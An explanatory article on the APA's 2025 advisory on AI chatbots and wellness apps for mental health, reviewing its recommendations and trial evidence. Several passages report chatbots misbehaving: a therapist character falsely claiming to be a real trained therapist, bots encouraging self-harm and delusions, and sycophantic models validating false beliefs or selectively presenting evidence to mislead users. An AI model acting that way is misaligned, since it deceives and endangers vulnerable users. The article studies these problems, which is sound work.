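# The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory on AI chatbots and wellness apps for mental health

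## What the advisory is and how it grew out of APA's work on young people

The *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) is a set of recommendations about the AI chatbots and wellness apps that people use for their mental health. The American Psychological Association (APA) published it on 13 November 2025 with a press release, *Artificial intelligence, wellness apps alone cannot solve mental health crisis* (2025). Its central statement is that these products should not replace a qualified clinician, though they may have a role as a "supportive adjunct, not substitute" in therapy that is already under way.

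Read strictly, that sentence covers only people who already have a therapist, yet APA begins the advisory with people who mostly do not. It attributes the popularity of chatbots to loneliness, a shortage of providers, and a health system that discourages providers from accepting insurance. It leaves researchers to determine whether AI tools can safely support patients on long waiting lists.

APA is the largest scientific and professional organisation for psychology in the United States, and is separate from the American Psychiatric Association. APA Services (2026), its companion organisation, puts APA's membership at more than 173,000 clinicians, researchers, educators, consultants and students. APA is a nonprofit with no regulatory power. Its health advisories are guidance from expert panels and have no legal effect, so the November advisory does not bind developers, even though it often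 uses the word "must". In a footnote to its *Health Advisory on Social Media Use in Adolescence* (2023), APA wrote that the recommendations "are not professional practice guidelines" and were meant to provide information based on psychological science.

Generative AI chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. The model writes a reply by making that prediction repeatedly, so its answers follow no fixed script. Developers usually train it further on people's judgements of which replies are better.

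### From social media to chatbots, 2023 to 2025

APA's work on chatbots grew out of its work on social media. Doucleff (2023), in *Psychologists issue health advisory for teens and social media*, reported on 9 May 2023 that APA had issued its first recommendations on teenagers' social media use. The panel wrote that the effects of social media likely depend on what teenagers can do and see online, their existing strengths and vulnerabilities, and the setting they grow up in. It declined to call social media good or bad in itself, and acknowledged that few studies had established cause and effect, partly because technology companies had not shared their data with independent scientists.

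A year later, in *Potential Risks of Content, Features, and Functions* (2024), APA criticized the industry for making few meaningful changes and the federal government for adopting no policies. It also warned against relying on age limits alone, arguing that they do nothing for users above the limit and that some of the vulnerabilities at issue persist past 18. APA was still writing about social media, but its reasoning already applied to adults as well as children.

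In December 2024, concerned about chatbots posing as clinicians, APA wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency. It asked the FTC to investigate chatbot makers, including Character.AI, whose app lets users create and talk to AI characters. According to Harrison Dupré, in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, the letter was prompted by two lawsuits over minors who had used the app. The second suit drew attention to the many characters styled as therapists and psychologists. Arthur Evans, APA's chief executive, wrote that such misrepresentation "seems to fit squarely within the mission of the FTC". Character.AI pointed to the disclaimer at the foot of each chat saying that the character is not a real person. When Harrison Dupré asked one of the app's popular therapist characters whether it was an AI, it answered that it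 was "a real-life trained therapist".

Evans made the case in person to an FTC panel in February 2025. According to a New York Times story carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), he cited a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after interacting with a character that claimed to be a licensed therapist, and a 17-year-old in Texas who grew violent toward his parents while he was corresponding with a supposed psychologist. Both accounts come from lawsuits, and neither can establish that a chatbot caused what happened. Besides objecting to the false credentials, Evans said the bots had encouraged dangerous beliefs instead of challenging them, using algorithms "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do". A better disclaimer would not stop bots from doing this. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, became one of the main concerns in the November advisory.

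S. Gabe Hatch, a clinical psychologist and AI entrepreneur, did not share the alarm. He had just published an experiment in which 830 people compared comments by ChatGPT and by human clinicians on fictional couples in therapy, and on the whole rated ChatGPT's higher. Hatch accepted that chatbots still needed human supervision, but told the Times that regulation should not hold back innovation while providers were so scarce. APA did not oppose chatbots outright either. Vaile Wright, its senior director of health care innovation and later a staff lead on the November advisory, told the news site Mashable that the task was to guide consumers to products that would actually help them.

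APA's first advisory on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* (2025), followed on 3 June 2025 (UNC School of Education, *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails, education*, 2025). It dealt with young people and almost every kind of AI. The first of its ten recommendations concerned simulated relationships. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the panel's reasoning that adolescents may struggle to tell a chatbot's simulated empathy from real understanding, and so will probably place "heightened trust" in AI characters and be more easily swayed by them.

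On 16 September 2025 Mitch Prinstein, APA's chief of psychology, took these concerns to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) attributed adolescents' vulnerability to a mismatch in brain development. The regions that drive the desire for social reward mature rapidly at puberty, while the prefrontal cortex, which restrains impulses, does not finish maturing until the mid-20s. Adolescents are therefore strongly drawn to a chatbot that is always available and always approving, and they have a limited ability to resist it. Prinstein added that APA had asked the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission to investigate chatbots that claim psychological expertise.

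In its November advisory, APA repeated much of what Prinstein had asked of Congress, some of it almost word for word, and broadened its scope. In September he had asked for a ban on selling health or personal data that AI systems collect from minors. APA repeated the sentence without the reference to minors, so the proposed ban covers everyone. It also extended his demand for "safe-by-default" settings to everyone. On 6 November, a week before publishing the advisory, APA also addressed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

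### How the November advisory differs from the one in June

In June 2025, APA examined how people aged roughly 10 to 25 might be affected by nearly every use of AI, from predictive text and shopping recommendations to automated grading and school admissions. Its November advisory covers consumers of all ages but only the use of AI for mental health.

This changed the recommendations. Nesi's *What should we do about kids and AI?* lists the ten from June, and three of them, on privacy, AI literacy and research funding, reappear in November under similar headings. The June advice on healthy boundaries with simulated relationships became a recommendation against unhealthy dependency. The November headings have no counterpart for some June items, such as encouraging uses of AI that help young people learn and develop, and protecting their voices and images from misuse. Parents and caregivers no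 longer have their own heading, though APA still gives them instructions under several of the eight recommendations. The biggest change concerns professional care. In June, according to Kaminske's *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, APA wanted AI systems to carry clear disclaimers that their output does not replace professional health advice. In November, APA made this its first recommendation and strengthened it, telling the public not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment.

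APA also widened its account of who is vulnerable. It had never treated age as the whole story, since the 2023 panel already allowed for differences between one teenager and another, but everyone it considered was young. The November advisory describes chatbots as amplifiers of vulnerabilities that people already have, and names four groups besides adolescents:

- people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose habit of seeking reassurance a chatbot may feed;
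- people with or prone to disordered thinking, whose delusions a personalised and agreeable chatbot may reinforce;
- socially isolated people, for whom a chatbot may become a substitute for human company;
- people in low-income communities, and in rural areas with little mental health care, for whom a chatbot may become the main source of support.

The evidence behind these additions is uneven. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, APA cites a 2020 study of reassurance seeking, which predates ChatGPT, so the link to chatbots is an inference from how the disorder works. For poor and rural communities, it cites federal material on children's mental health and rural access to health care, and writes only that the risk of dependency "might be higher". Both inferences are reasonable, but none of the cited sources is a study of people using chatbots.

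The advisory still singles out young people in its fifth recommendation, whose heading names children and teenagers alongside vulnerable populations. There, APA asks policymakers to require that AI systems accessible to minors be independently tested before release. For adults in the other groups, APA relies more on clinicians, asking them to screen patients for risky patterns of use.

### Which products it covers

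The advisory covers consumer technology that people use for mental health support, whether or not the maker intended that use. APA sorts this technology into three categories.

| Category | What the products are | APA's examples | APA's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | Generative AI systems that make no claim to address mental health, but that people use for entertainment, companionship or support | ChatGPT, Character.AI | Little to no evidence base, expert input or monitoring after release |
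| Wellness apps that use generative AI | Chatbots for stress or emotional well-being that make no medical claims, and so escape regulation as medical devices | Woebot, Sonia | Some have expert developers and a basis in tested theories; others are less transparent |
| Wellness apps without AI | Self-guided tools that promote a healthy lifestyle and general well-being | Mindfulness apps, symptom trackers | No regulation for safety or efficacy, and no cover under health privacy laws |

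Two of APA's examples fit their categories badly. APA defines general-purpose chatbots as systems for finding information, getting tasks done and generating ideas, which describes ChatGPT well but not Character.AI, a platform for role-play and fictional characters. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* resolves this by including companion AI, built to act like a person with whom the user can form a relationship, among general-purpose tools. APA also lists Woebot under generative AI, although it notes that Woebot "purports to use rules-based AI". The Salt Lake Tribune likewise describes Woebot as an early therapy chatbot that followed rules and scripts from mental health professionals. The difference matters for safety because professionals can check a script before any patient sees it, but can't check everything a generative model might write.

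The advisory excludes tools that providers use in their own work, such as administrative software and clinical decision support. It also excludes wearables, traditional telehealth and regulated digital therapeutics, meaning treatment apps such as those the FDA has approved. Whether it covers a product therefore depends partly on what the maker claims. It would cover a chatbot sold for "stress" but not a similar one that the FDA had approved to treat depression. APA regards the gap between a product's intended and actual use as a central failing of current regulation, and asks for standards that apply regardless of intent.

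### Who wrote it

Fifteen experts sat on the panel. Going by the posts that APA lists, eleven hold only university or medical school positions, at institutions that include Yale, Cornell, Stanford and the University of Washington. The other four have company posts:

- Alison Cerezo is a senior vice president at mpathic;
- David Cox is vice president of data science at Mosaic Pediatric Therapy, and also has a research post at Endicott College;
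- Don Grant advises Newport Healthcare on "healthy device management";
- Ernest Wayde founded Wayde AI.

The panel therefore had some direct knowledge of the industry, and some members' employers may have a stake in how people use technology in care. APA also cites research by panel members. For example, it cites a 2016 trial by Brian Doss of an online programme for couples as evidence that digital tools can improve relationships. Citing panel members' work is common when a small field reviews itself, but it is a reason to give outside evaluations more weight.

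None of the thirteen people on the 2023 social media panel sat on the November 2025 panel. Dorothy Espelage and Jacqueline Nesi, who study young people, had served on both the 2023 and June 2025 panels. Two people who had worked on the 2023 advisory also worked on the November one as APA staff. Prinstein, who had co-chaired the 2023 panel, was a staff consultant, and Corbin Evans, who had contributed to the 2023 advisory, was a staff lead along with Wright and Ludmila Nunes.

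### The eight recommendations

Under each recommendation APA gives separate instructions to some or all of its audiences: the public, parents and educators, clinicians, developers, policymakers and researchers. In brief, the eight are:

1. Do not rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment.
2. Prevent unhealthy relationships with chatbots and dependence on them.
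3. Put privacy first and protect users' data.
4. Protect users from false credentials, misinformation, biased output and the illusion that a product works.
5. Create specific safeguards for children, teenagers and vulnerable populations.
6. Teach AI and digital literacy.
7. Fund rigorous research on these products and give researchers access to the data they need.
8. Do not let the promise of AI displace the work of repairing access to mental health care.

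## Why APA says chatbots should not replace a clinician

APA spreads its case against substitution over the advisory's background notes and its first recommendation. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Mental health care takes certain abilities. APA lists knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, understanding the person's history and circumstances, reading non-verbal cues, assessing and responding to clinical risk, and cultural competence.
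2. Researchers have reached no consensus that chatbots or wellness apps have these abilities.
3. The studies that show a benefit concern tools built for mental health, not general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.
4. Even the purpose-built tools lack large, high-quality trials of whether they work and are safe.
5. People may therefore use these products as an adjunct to a clinician's treatment, but not as a substitute for it.

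When a chatbot is an adjunct, the clinician still does the work that a substitute would take over, including noticing when a patient is getting worse. APA's example of an adjunct is a patient with social anxiety who rehearses introductions with a chatbot and then practises them with people. APA also wants patients to tell their clinicians which tools they use, so that the clinician can catch advice that is unsafe or conflicts with the treatment plan.

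### The abilities that treatment needs

Some of the gaps follow from how the products work. Most chatbots take in text or speech, so they miss the facial expressions and body language that clinicians use in an assessment. Other gaps concern how chatbots behave, for which APA relies partly on two 2025 papers. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, by Iftikhar and colleagues, draws on practitioners' knowledge to build a framework of ethical violations, and APA cites it for the lack of consensus. Moore and colleagues concluded that language models express stigma and respond inappropriately, and that this prevents them from safely replacing mental health providers. APA cites their paper for the harm that an over-agreeable chatbot can do and for the risk of discriminatory advice to marginalised groups.

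Both papers give good reason to doubt that the models of the time were ready to treat anyone. They can't settle the matter for later models, and the results from 2026 are mixed, so "no consensus" is still a fair description. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, described research that scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot showed remarkable empathy but was inconsistent in adapting to each user the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Tang (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, reported similarly mixed results from the University of Southern California, where models did well on empathy but struggled with safety. By contrast, Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) covers a study in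 which an AI system beat human therapists at CBT, though the study was run by Limbic, the company that sells the system.

Consensus is also a hard standard to meet, because clinicians often disagree about which treatments suit which patients. A chatbot could therefore give advice as good as many clinicians' without a scientific consensus behind it. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 language models to questions about 19 case descriptions, and used no answer key because of this disagreement. They wrote each case three ways, as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many models answered the clinician version much as a colleague would, and gave simpler, more hedged advice in response to the other two. When the question asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, the models more often named options they had rated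 as poor first choices, though usually with conditions attached.

A tool may also help without having a therapist's abilities. A self-help workbook has none of them, and APA accepts that some wellness tools without AI can be safe and beneficial when people use them as intended. The list of abilities therefore supports the claim that a chatbot can't replace a clinician, but not the stronger claim that it can't help. Unlike a workbook, though, a chatbot will reply to someone in crisis, and APA calls the ability of these tools to manage a crisis "limited and unpredictable".

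### Therabot and the choice of comparison group

The best-known evidence of benefit is the trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth have been developing since 2019. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published it in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025, and APA cites it in the advisory. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), the 210 participants had major depressive disorder or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to unlimited use of Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list with no access.

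SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that symptoms in the Therabot group fell by about 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorder concerns. Participants also described a bond with the chatbot comparable to the one people report with human clinicians. The percentages are changes from the group's own starting point, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. SmarterArticles adds that clinicians monitored the participants and could step in, and that the public can't download Therabot.

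It is easier for a chatbot to outperform a waiting list than standard care. In a hypothetical trial, everyone starts with a depression score of 16 out of 27. Eight weeks later, the average score is 10 among people using a chatbot, 11 among people receiving standard care and 14 among people on a waiting list.

| Invented example | Improvement in chatbot group | Improvement in comparison group | Apparent effect of chatbot |
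|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison group | 6 points | none measured | 6 points |
| Waiting list | 6 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| Standard care | 6 points | 5 points | 1 point |

The waiting-list group improves a little because people tend to join a trial when they feel worst, and many then return towards their usual state. The people in standard care improve more because they also get treatment, and with it attention and hope of recovery. The chatbot does equally well in every row, and only the comparison group changes. To show that a chatbot can replace a clinician, researchers need a comparison like the one in the last row. In its seventh recommendation, APA asks researchers to move beyond waiting lists once a tool shows evidence of efficacy and no harm, and to compare it with current evidence-based practice, with long-term follow-up.

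The first row describes a study such as the pilot of Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI trained for mental health. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year. The study's data now run to September 2026. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.) But when the researchers grouped participants by how their symptoms and social lives changed over those ten weeks, 57.2% were in the group they called non-responders.

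The pilot had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement Ash caused. Hull and colleagues acknowledge that spontaneous recovery or a placebo effect might explain it, and argue that the improvement exceeds what other studies have found in untreated or placebo groups, but those groups contained different people. The results also leave out anyone who quit before completing a follow-up assessment. The gains lasted to 12 months, but only 35% of participants used Ash at all in the second half of the year, which makes it even harder to attribute the gains to the chatbot.

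Patricia Areán co-authored the pilot and also sat on APA's advisory panel, where APA identifies her by her post at the University of Washington. This connection is relevant when weighing either document, although the advisory's conclusions hardly favour Slingshot.

### Evidence on general-purpose chatbots

APA wrote that the existing research on ChatGPT and similar products relied on methods too weak for strong conclusions, and gave a qualitative study of ChatGPT users as an example. It had also seen a more favourable survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues, and had presented the findings to an FDA advisory committee. The slides, *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Wright, 2025), reported that 48.7% of participants had used a language model for psychological support in the past year. Of these users, 63.4% reported that their mental health had improved, and 9.0% had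 encountered harmful responses. The advisory cites the survey only for how common such use is, and omits the figures on improvement and harmful responses.

The two figures would have given readers some evidence of both help and harm, but neither is a reliable rate. Users judged their own improvement with no comparison group, and a person in distress may not recognise a harmful reply. The participants were probably unusual too, since the same slides report that 34% of US adults had ever tried ChatGPT.

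In April 2026, Kuta, Novak and colleagues published *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a randomised trial of 147 adults in three groups. One group used ChatMind, a generative chatbot for solution-focused therapy, which helps people set goals and find small steps towards them. Another used the ordinary ChatGPT app, with instructions to talk about whatever was bothering them as if to an AI therapist. The third received nothing. Both chatbot groups were to hold nine sessions over three weeks.

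On a standard depression questionnaire, the ChatGPT group improved by 2.47 points more than the group that received nothing (0.44 standard deviations), and the ChatMind group by 2.67 points more (0.47 standard deviations). The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure.

APA can therefore no longer say that no study of general-purpose chatbots shows a benefit, but the new evidence is weak. Kuta and colleagues had not planned to compare ChatGPT with no treatment, and they did not correct that comparison for testing several outcomes. The p-value was 0.02, and a simple correction for four outcomes would raise it to about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. Both chatbots' gains on the main depression measure were smaller than the roughly 3.3 points researchers treat as the smallest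 change that matters to patients. More than a third of participants did not complete the final survey. The trial was also too small to show that ChatGPT is as good as the purpose-built tool, ChatMind. The results on the main depression measure are compatible with a moderate advantage for either chatbot.

The ChatGPT app in the trial ran mostly on GPT-4o between November 2024 and February 2025. The results don't show whether newer models would do better or worse.

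### Whether better trials have arrived

When APA wrote the advisory, researchers had rarely tested whether the newest chatbots, those built on large language models, improved symptoms. SmarterArticles cites a review by Hua and colleagues of 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024. Of all the studies, 47% tested whether symptoms improved, compared with only 16% of those on large language model chatbots.

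By late 2026, there were enough trials for several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. SmarterArticles reports one by Sohn and colleagues, covering 39 randomised trials of chatbots. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises another that included only generative AI. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers chatbots that deliver CBT, and *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students. The table gives their results in standard deviations.

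| Trials in the analysis | Reduction in depression | Reduction in anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots (39 trials) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Generative AI only (20 trials) | 0.21 | 0.14, not significant |
| CBT chatbots (10 studies for depression, 8 for anxiety) | 0.40 | 0.03, not significant |
| University students, against no treatment or a low-intensity alternative (3 comparisons for depression, 4 for anxiety) | 0.41 | 0.44 |

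The four analyses may share some trials, so they can't be counted as independent confirmations. All four show a small to moderate short-term effect on depression, but their results for anxiety differ. The generative AI row is the most relevant to current products and has the least certain result. Yesil notes that a stricter statistical method widened the range of plausible effects on depression to include zero. Of the 20 trials, 14 had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk, and few followed participants beyond three months. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of their 39 trials at high risk of bias, mainly because participants always know whether they are talking to a chatbot.

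The effect tends to shrink when chatbots are compared with stronger alternatives, as in the invented example. In the student analysis, chatbots showed no reliable advantage over other conversational programs, although only two small comparisons were available. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. They gave 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression either Limbic's generative AI app or a digital workbook with the same CBT curriculum. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their symptoms improved no more. App users who chose its guided therapy sessions did see a larger fall in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated from the start. Most of the researchers work for Limbic, which had expected the app to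 do better, so the lack of an overall advantage is more credible.

A 12-week trial by Shoshani and colleagues compared AI with human treatment for university students in distress. Students using a conversational AI platform ended with lower anxiety than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). This is the most direct challenge to APA's position so far. But Baranwal (2026), in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, describes the improvements as modest and self-reported. Group therapy for students is also very different from individual treatment for severe illness. The researchers saw the platform's likely role as "an adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*. That goes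 slightly further than APA's wording, since early intervention can begin before a person has a therapist.

Longer studies are still scarce. In one, access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year, as Yesil (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*. Shroff (2026) appears to cover the same study in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*.

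APA's complaint about the lack of large, high-quality trials therefore still holds, although the problem is now more the quality of trials than their number. The complaint also applies to APA's own advice to use chatbots alongside a clinician. Kuta and colleagues excluded people under psychiatric treatment, and McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who were seeing a therapist, so both trials tested chatbots on their own rather than as adjuncts. Kuta and colleagues cite evidence that mental health apps can make ordinary treatment more effective when patients use them between sessions. But for generative chatbots, APA's case for the adjunct role rests more on the protection a clinician offers than on trials.

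### Missing evidence and evidence of harm

A lack of good trials does not by itself show that chatbots harm people, but APA also cites chatbots that have encouraged self-harm, eating disorders and delusional thinking. These cases show that serious harm can happen, but not how often. According to SmarterArticles, Diel and colleagues examined 119 papers in an August 2026 review and catalogued 22 types of harm from language model chatbots. They concluded that it remained unclear how often problems such as sycophancy and false information occur and how they affect users.

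The trials' safety results look reassuring, but they provide little evidence about the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous. Kuta and colleagues recorded no safety incidents, and McFadyen and colleagues found no difference in adverse events between the app and the workbook. In the Ash pilot, automatic safeguards flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for possible crisis content. Clinicians judged that Ash had directed all of these users to appropriate help, and found no missed crises in a random sample of 1,200 sessions. However, Hull and colleagues excluded people with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts that needed urgent referral, and McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves.

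Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for emotional support. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more replies that could facilitate harm, and more reliance on the chatbot, than the others did. Both groups reported benefits. The results are self-reported, and people in greater danger may also have raised more dangerous subjects.

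Because the risk of using a chatbot is unknown, the sensible choice depends on what other care is available. If a person can see a qualified clinician, whose methods have evidence behind them, that uncertainty is enough for APA to conclude that a chatbot should not replace the clinician, even without proof of harm.

### When the alternative is no care

This reasoning is much weaker for someone who can't get a clinician. Kuta and colleagues argue that generative chatbots could support people who are waiting for therapy, can't afford it or would not otherwise seek it. They cite estimates that waits for mental health services average more than three months and that 58% of people with clinical-level problems seek no professional help. In low-income countries, fewer than one in ten people with depression or anxiety receive any care, according to World Health Organization figures cited by SmarterArticles.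 Access varies widely, however. The typical wait in England's public talking therapy service is 21 days.

For people on a waiting list, a trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list is the right one, because it matches the choice they face. The Therabot trial therefore bears more directly on whether chatbots help people who are waiting than on whether they can replace clinicians. However, clinicians monitored its participants, and most people who use a chatbot at home don't have that protection. People who are waiting could also use a workbook. McFadyen and colleagues found that a static workbook did as well as a chatbot on symptoms, and a workbook carries no risk of generating a dangerous reply. Their trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either one helped.

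In its eighth recommendation, APA accepts that AI could expand access to care, but calls putting unregulated chatbots ahead of investment in human care "an abdication of our responsibility". It asks policymakers to train and retain more clinicians, broaden insurance coverage, and pay for AI tools that work within the health system. This is a good answer to a government or insurer tempted to use chatbots as cheap therapists, but it offers little to someone who needs help this month. Wright told the FDA committee that federal projections show too few providers through 2037. APA has no interim advice for people on waiting lists, only its open question to researchers.

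Lack of access only partly explains why people turn to chatbots. Most of the people whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for using AI was that they did not want to burden others. The researchers had sought out people with diagnoses or serious symptoms, who are more likely than most to be in treatment. APA's advice to use chatbots as an adjunct to care suits such users in principle, but it depends on their telling a clinician about the chatbot, and people who fear being a burden may be slow to do that.

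## Sycophancy and emotional dependence

A chatbot that relieves symptoms in a trial could still harm people at home by agreeing with ideas that someone ought to question or by replacing other people in their lives. The American Psychological Association discusses these risks mainly in the second recommendation of its advisory, which does not distinguish between four problems that arise in different places.

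| | What it is | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The model agrees with, flatters or validates the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest | Mainly in training |
| Anthropomorphism | The user attributes empathy, consciousness or intent to the chatbot | In the user, though avatars and warm replies encourage it |
| Design for engagement | The company builds the product to hold attention, as social media companies do with endless feeds | In product decisions |
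| Emotional dependence | The user relies on the chatbot so heavily that it displaces relationships or interferes with daily life | In the user's life, over time |

Any of these can occur without the others. A test conversation from *Lost in Delusion* (2026) shows anthropomorphism without sycophancy. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that leaning on an AI while neglecting sleep and food was a warning sign. The user took this bluntness as proof of empathy and concluded that the model was becoming aware, which the model denied.

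### Support without challenge

APA also warns that chatbots can create a false sense of therapeutic alliance, the trusting working relationship between patient and therapist. A strong alliance is one of the best predictors of successful treatment, and users can bond with a chatbot, as Therabot's participants did. But APA says the relationship is one-sided, even if the user feels otherwise. It adds that therapists learn to challenge patients as well as support them, whereas many chatbots validate whatever the user expresses.

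Suppose a man says that his colleagues went to lunch without him because they are plotting to get him fired. A sycophantic chatbot would agree that he is right to be on his guard. A therapist would take the hurt seriously, then ask what else might explain the lunch and how he could find out. The therapeutic alliance helps him tolerate the question. Jared Moore, who studies the chat logs of people with delusions, told Stanford University (2026) that chatbots often put a positive spin on delusional thoughts and dismiss counterevidence, while projecting warmth.

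Challenging users without supporting them also causes problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not confirm the user's delusion in the conversation above, but *Lost in Delusion* rates it as more dismissive than GPT-5.5 across its tests. A person in distress may leave a dismissive chatbot for a more agreeable one.

### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

For the way sycophancy might worsen an illness, APA relies heavily on Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, which it cites five times. *Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The proposed loop has four steps:

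1. The people who rate a model's replies during training tend to prefer ones that comfort them or fit what they already believe, so the training rewards agreement.
2. A user describes a distorted belief, and the chatbot validates it in fluent, confident language. The user takes this as an independent opinion.
3. The user returns to the subject with a stronger version of the belief.
4. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so it adapts to the stronger version and validates that too.

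In *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues linked human ratings to models' tendency to agree with users' mistaken claims. Dohnány and colleagues call this a proxy failure because developers want to serve people's long-term interests, but a thumbs-up measures only whether someone liked the reply.

The researchers tested the rest of the loop in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But no human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The advisory does not mention that they call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

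A user need not be gullible to fall into this loop. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and found that even this user can spiral into delusion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers an explanation. A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user without stating anything false, by selecting examples that fit the user's theory, which the user then treats as a fair sample of the world.

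Suppose the man in the example thinks there is a 30% chance of a plot, and that closed-door meetings are twice as likely if there is one. Each meeting he learns of then doubles the odds. If the chatbot points out three meetings and omits every friendly gesture, his estimate rises to 46%, then 63%, then 77%. His arithmetic is correct at each step, but he wrongly assumes that nobody selected the evidence.

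In an experiment in the same paper, people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds. The effect was small (0.24 standard deviations), but it appeared in a task that gave them no emotional reason to want agreement.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the loop in real chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the users influenced the chatbots. This is stronger evidence than the simulations. However, everyone in the sample had shown delusional thinking, so the study can't show how often chatbot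 use leads to delusions, or who would have developed them anyway.

For the same reason, "AI psychosis", a phrase APA puts in quotation marks, is a label for a set of reports and not a diagnosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases were suffering from. It also objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, in which a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic, because a chatbot does not have psychosis.

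### How reassurance-seeking differs from delusion

APA also applies the idea of a feedback loop to obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), though the loop works differently there. A woman with OCD who fears that she left the stove on might ask a chatbot whether her house could burn down. If it answers, correctly, that this is very unlikely, her anxiety falls, and she learns to ask again for relief when the doubt returns an hour later. The chatbot will answer each time, whereas a friend would eventually tire of the question and a therapist would help her leave it unanswered so that she could learn that the anxiety fades by itself.

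Nothing the chatbot told the woman with OCD was false. She is in doubt and wants certainty, whereas a person with a delusion is already convinced and receives agreement. Dohnány and colleagues add that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which may give a chatbot's agreement more weight. A model that stopped endorsing false beliefs would therefore be safer for the man who suspects a plot, but no safer for her. To help her, it would have to recognise that she was repeatedly asking for reassurance and stop giving it.

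### What experiments show about sycophancy

Researchers can randomly assign people to more or less sycophantic chatbots, although they can't ethically try to induce psychosis. APA cites two papers for its statement that sycophantic chatbots can make people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. One of them, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, studied the behaviour of models and did not measure changes in users' attitudes.

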